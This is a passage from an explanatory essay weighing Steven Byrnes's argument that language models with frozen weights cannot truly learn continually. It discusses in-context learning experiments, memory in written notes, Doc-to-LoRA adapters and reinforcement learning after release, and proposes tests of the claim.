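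Byrnes argues that a model could not pick up this ability from its training data, even though the data contain many records of people learning things. In 2013 DeepMind built a deep Q network, a program that learned to play Atari games starting from random weights. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, developers train a transformer to imitate the program's moves across a million rounds of learning, from its first clumsy attempts to expert play. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue from there.

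To imitate the learner correctly, the transformer would have to keep improving as the learner does. The learner improves because a training algorithm keeps changing its weights, but the transformer's weights are fixed. The transformer would therefore have to reproduce the effects of those changes using only the temporary numbers it computes from its input. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless for more than a few steps of learning, even if the transformer can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning.

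He accepts that an ideal imitator could do it, because an imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually identify the learning algorithm and run it. But real training only finds the transformer that best fits the examples, and running a huge collection of large learning algorithms to see which one fits would take far too much computation. He concludes that, in practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run it. He applies the same argument to people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but be unable to imitate how he changes during that month.

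### Is the argument sound?

The argument isn't a strict proof of impossibility, because a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation. It could write out another network's weights and update them in text, but this would be far too slow. Updating a million weights a million times would take 10^12 tokens, even at one token per changed weight. At 100 tokens a second, that is more than 300 years. Byrnes's argument therefore holds in practice if the transformer has to copy the learner's method.

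But a model may reach the same skill in another way. AlphaZero needed millions of games because it started with no knowledge. A language model given a new game can reason about its rules using what it knows about other games, and may need only a few trials. Byrnes's example shows only that a language model can't reproduce a slow learning process, not that it can't learn what the process would have taught.

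A small experiment also provides a counterexample. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning agents getting better at simple tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a grid. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved by trial and error at new versions of the tasks. Byrnes is hesitant to accept this as evidence of a general ability to learn, because the transformer may have learned only one useful strategy, which is to explore until it finds the goal and then go straight back to it.

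### Longer prompts and better notes

Byrnes disagrees with people who think that a model can learn from anything in its prompt, so a long enough prompt would solve the problem. He imagines giving a model a huge textbook on a new field of science, wildly different from anything in its training data, and is sure that the model could not understand the field, criticise it and build on it. This is an opinion rather than a result, but researchers could test something similar by removing a whole subject from a model's training data and then putting a textbook on that subject in its prompt.

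The best 2026 evidence on a smaller scale comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules players have to discover. GPT-6 Astra got almost everything right when it kept its earlier reasoning, so a model can learn something new from its own experiments without any change to its weights. It did much worse with only its own notes, which left out a good deal that it needed. The games are also tiny compared with a science, since all the rules of one fit on about a page.

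Defenders of written memory say that an agent could keep adding to a database until it held the equivalent of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. It would be strange to say that such a system had learned nothing. Byrnes would call this information rather than knowledge. The distinction makes sense for a skill such as Go, which nobody can master by looking things up. It is less clear for research, because people built modern science largely by writing things down for others, and a written result often changes what a reader can do next.

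In practice, the notes are hard to use well. An agent has to find the right note among thousands, recognise that it applies, and read it again each time. CodeScientist didn't attempt this. Its five runs on each idea were independent, so a bug it had fixed in one run could easily come back in the next.

### Putting findings into the weights

The most direct solution is to train the model on what it has found. Full retraining is expensive, and further training on new material can damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In February 2026 the AI company Sakana published a faster method, Doc-to-LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small adapter that modifies their effect. A typical adapter for a table of 16.8 million weights (4,096 by 4,096) has about 65,000 numbers. Developers normally have to train each adapter, but Sakana trained a second network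 that reads a document and produces the adapter immediately.

This removes part of the objection, because a model's weights can now change soon after it learns something. Byrnes still doesn't count it as real continual learning, because storing a document's contents in the weights is not the same as developing a new way of thinking and building on it for years. His critics answer that if a model with fixed weights really understood its subject, quick updates of this kind would be enough. If they are right, his main complaint is about how well models understand things, and continual learning is secondary.

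Reinforcement learning comes closer to what he has in mind, since it changes the weights according to what worked, and he accepts AlphaZero as an example. Language model developers could in principle continue it after release, using the results of real experiments as rewards. Those rewards would be scarce, because testing a protein requires a laboratory, whereas trying a Go move takes very little computation.

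AI companies already use a slow version of this process. Their agents run experiments on how to train models, and researchers choose the ideas that worked and use them to train the next model. People and programs outside the model organise the retraining, but the combined system learns from its experiments, and people do a shrinking share of the work.

A direct test would be to give an agent a long series of related research problems and compare its performance on the later ones with that of a copy that had not worked on the earlier ones. If the experienced agent's advantage kept growing over months, Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge would matter much less. If the advantage levelled off after a few problems, that would be good evidence for the limit he describes.
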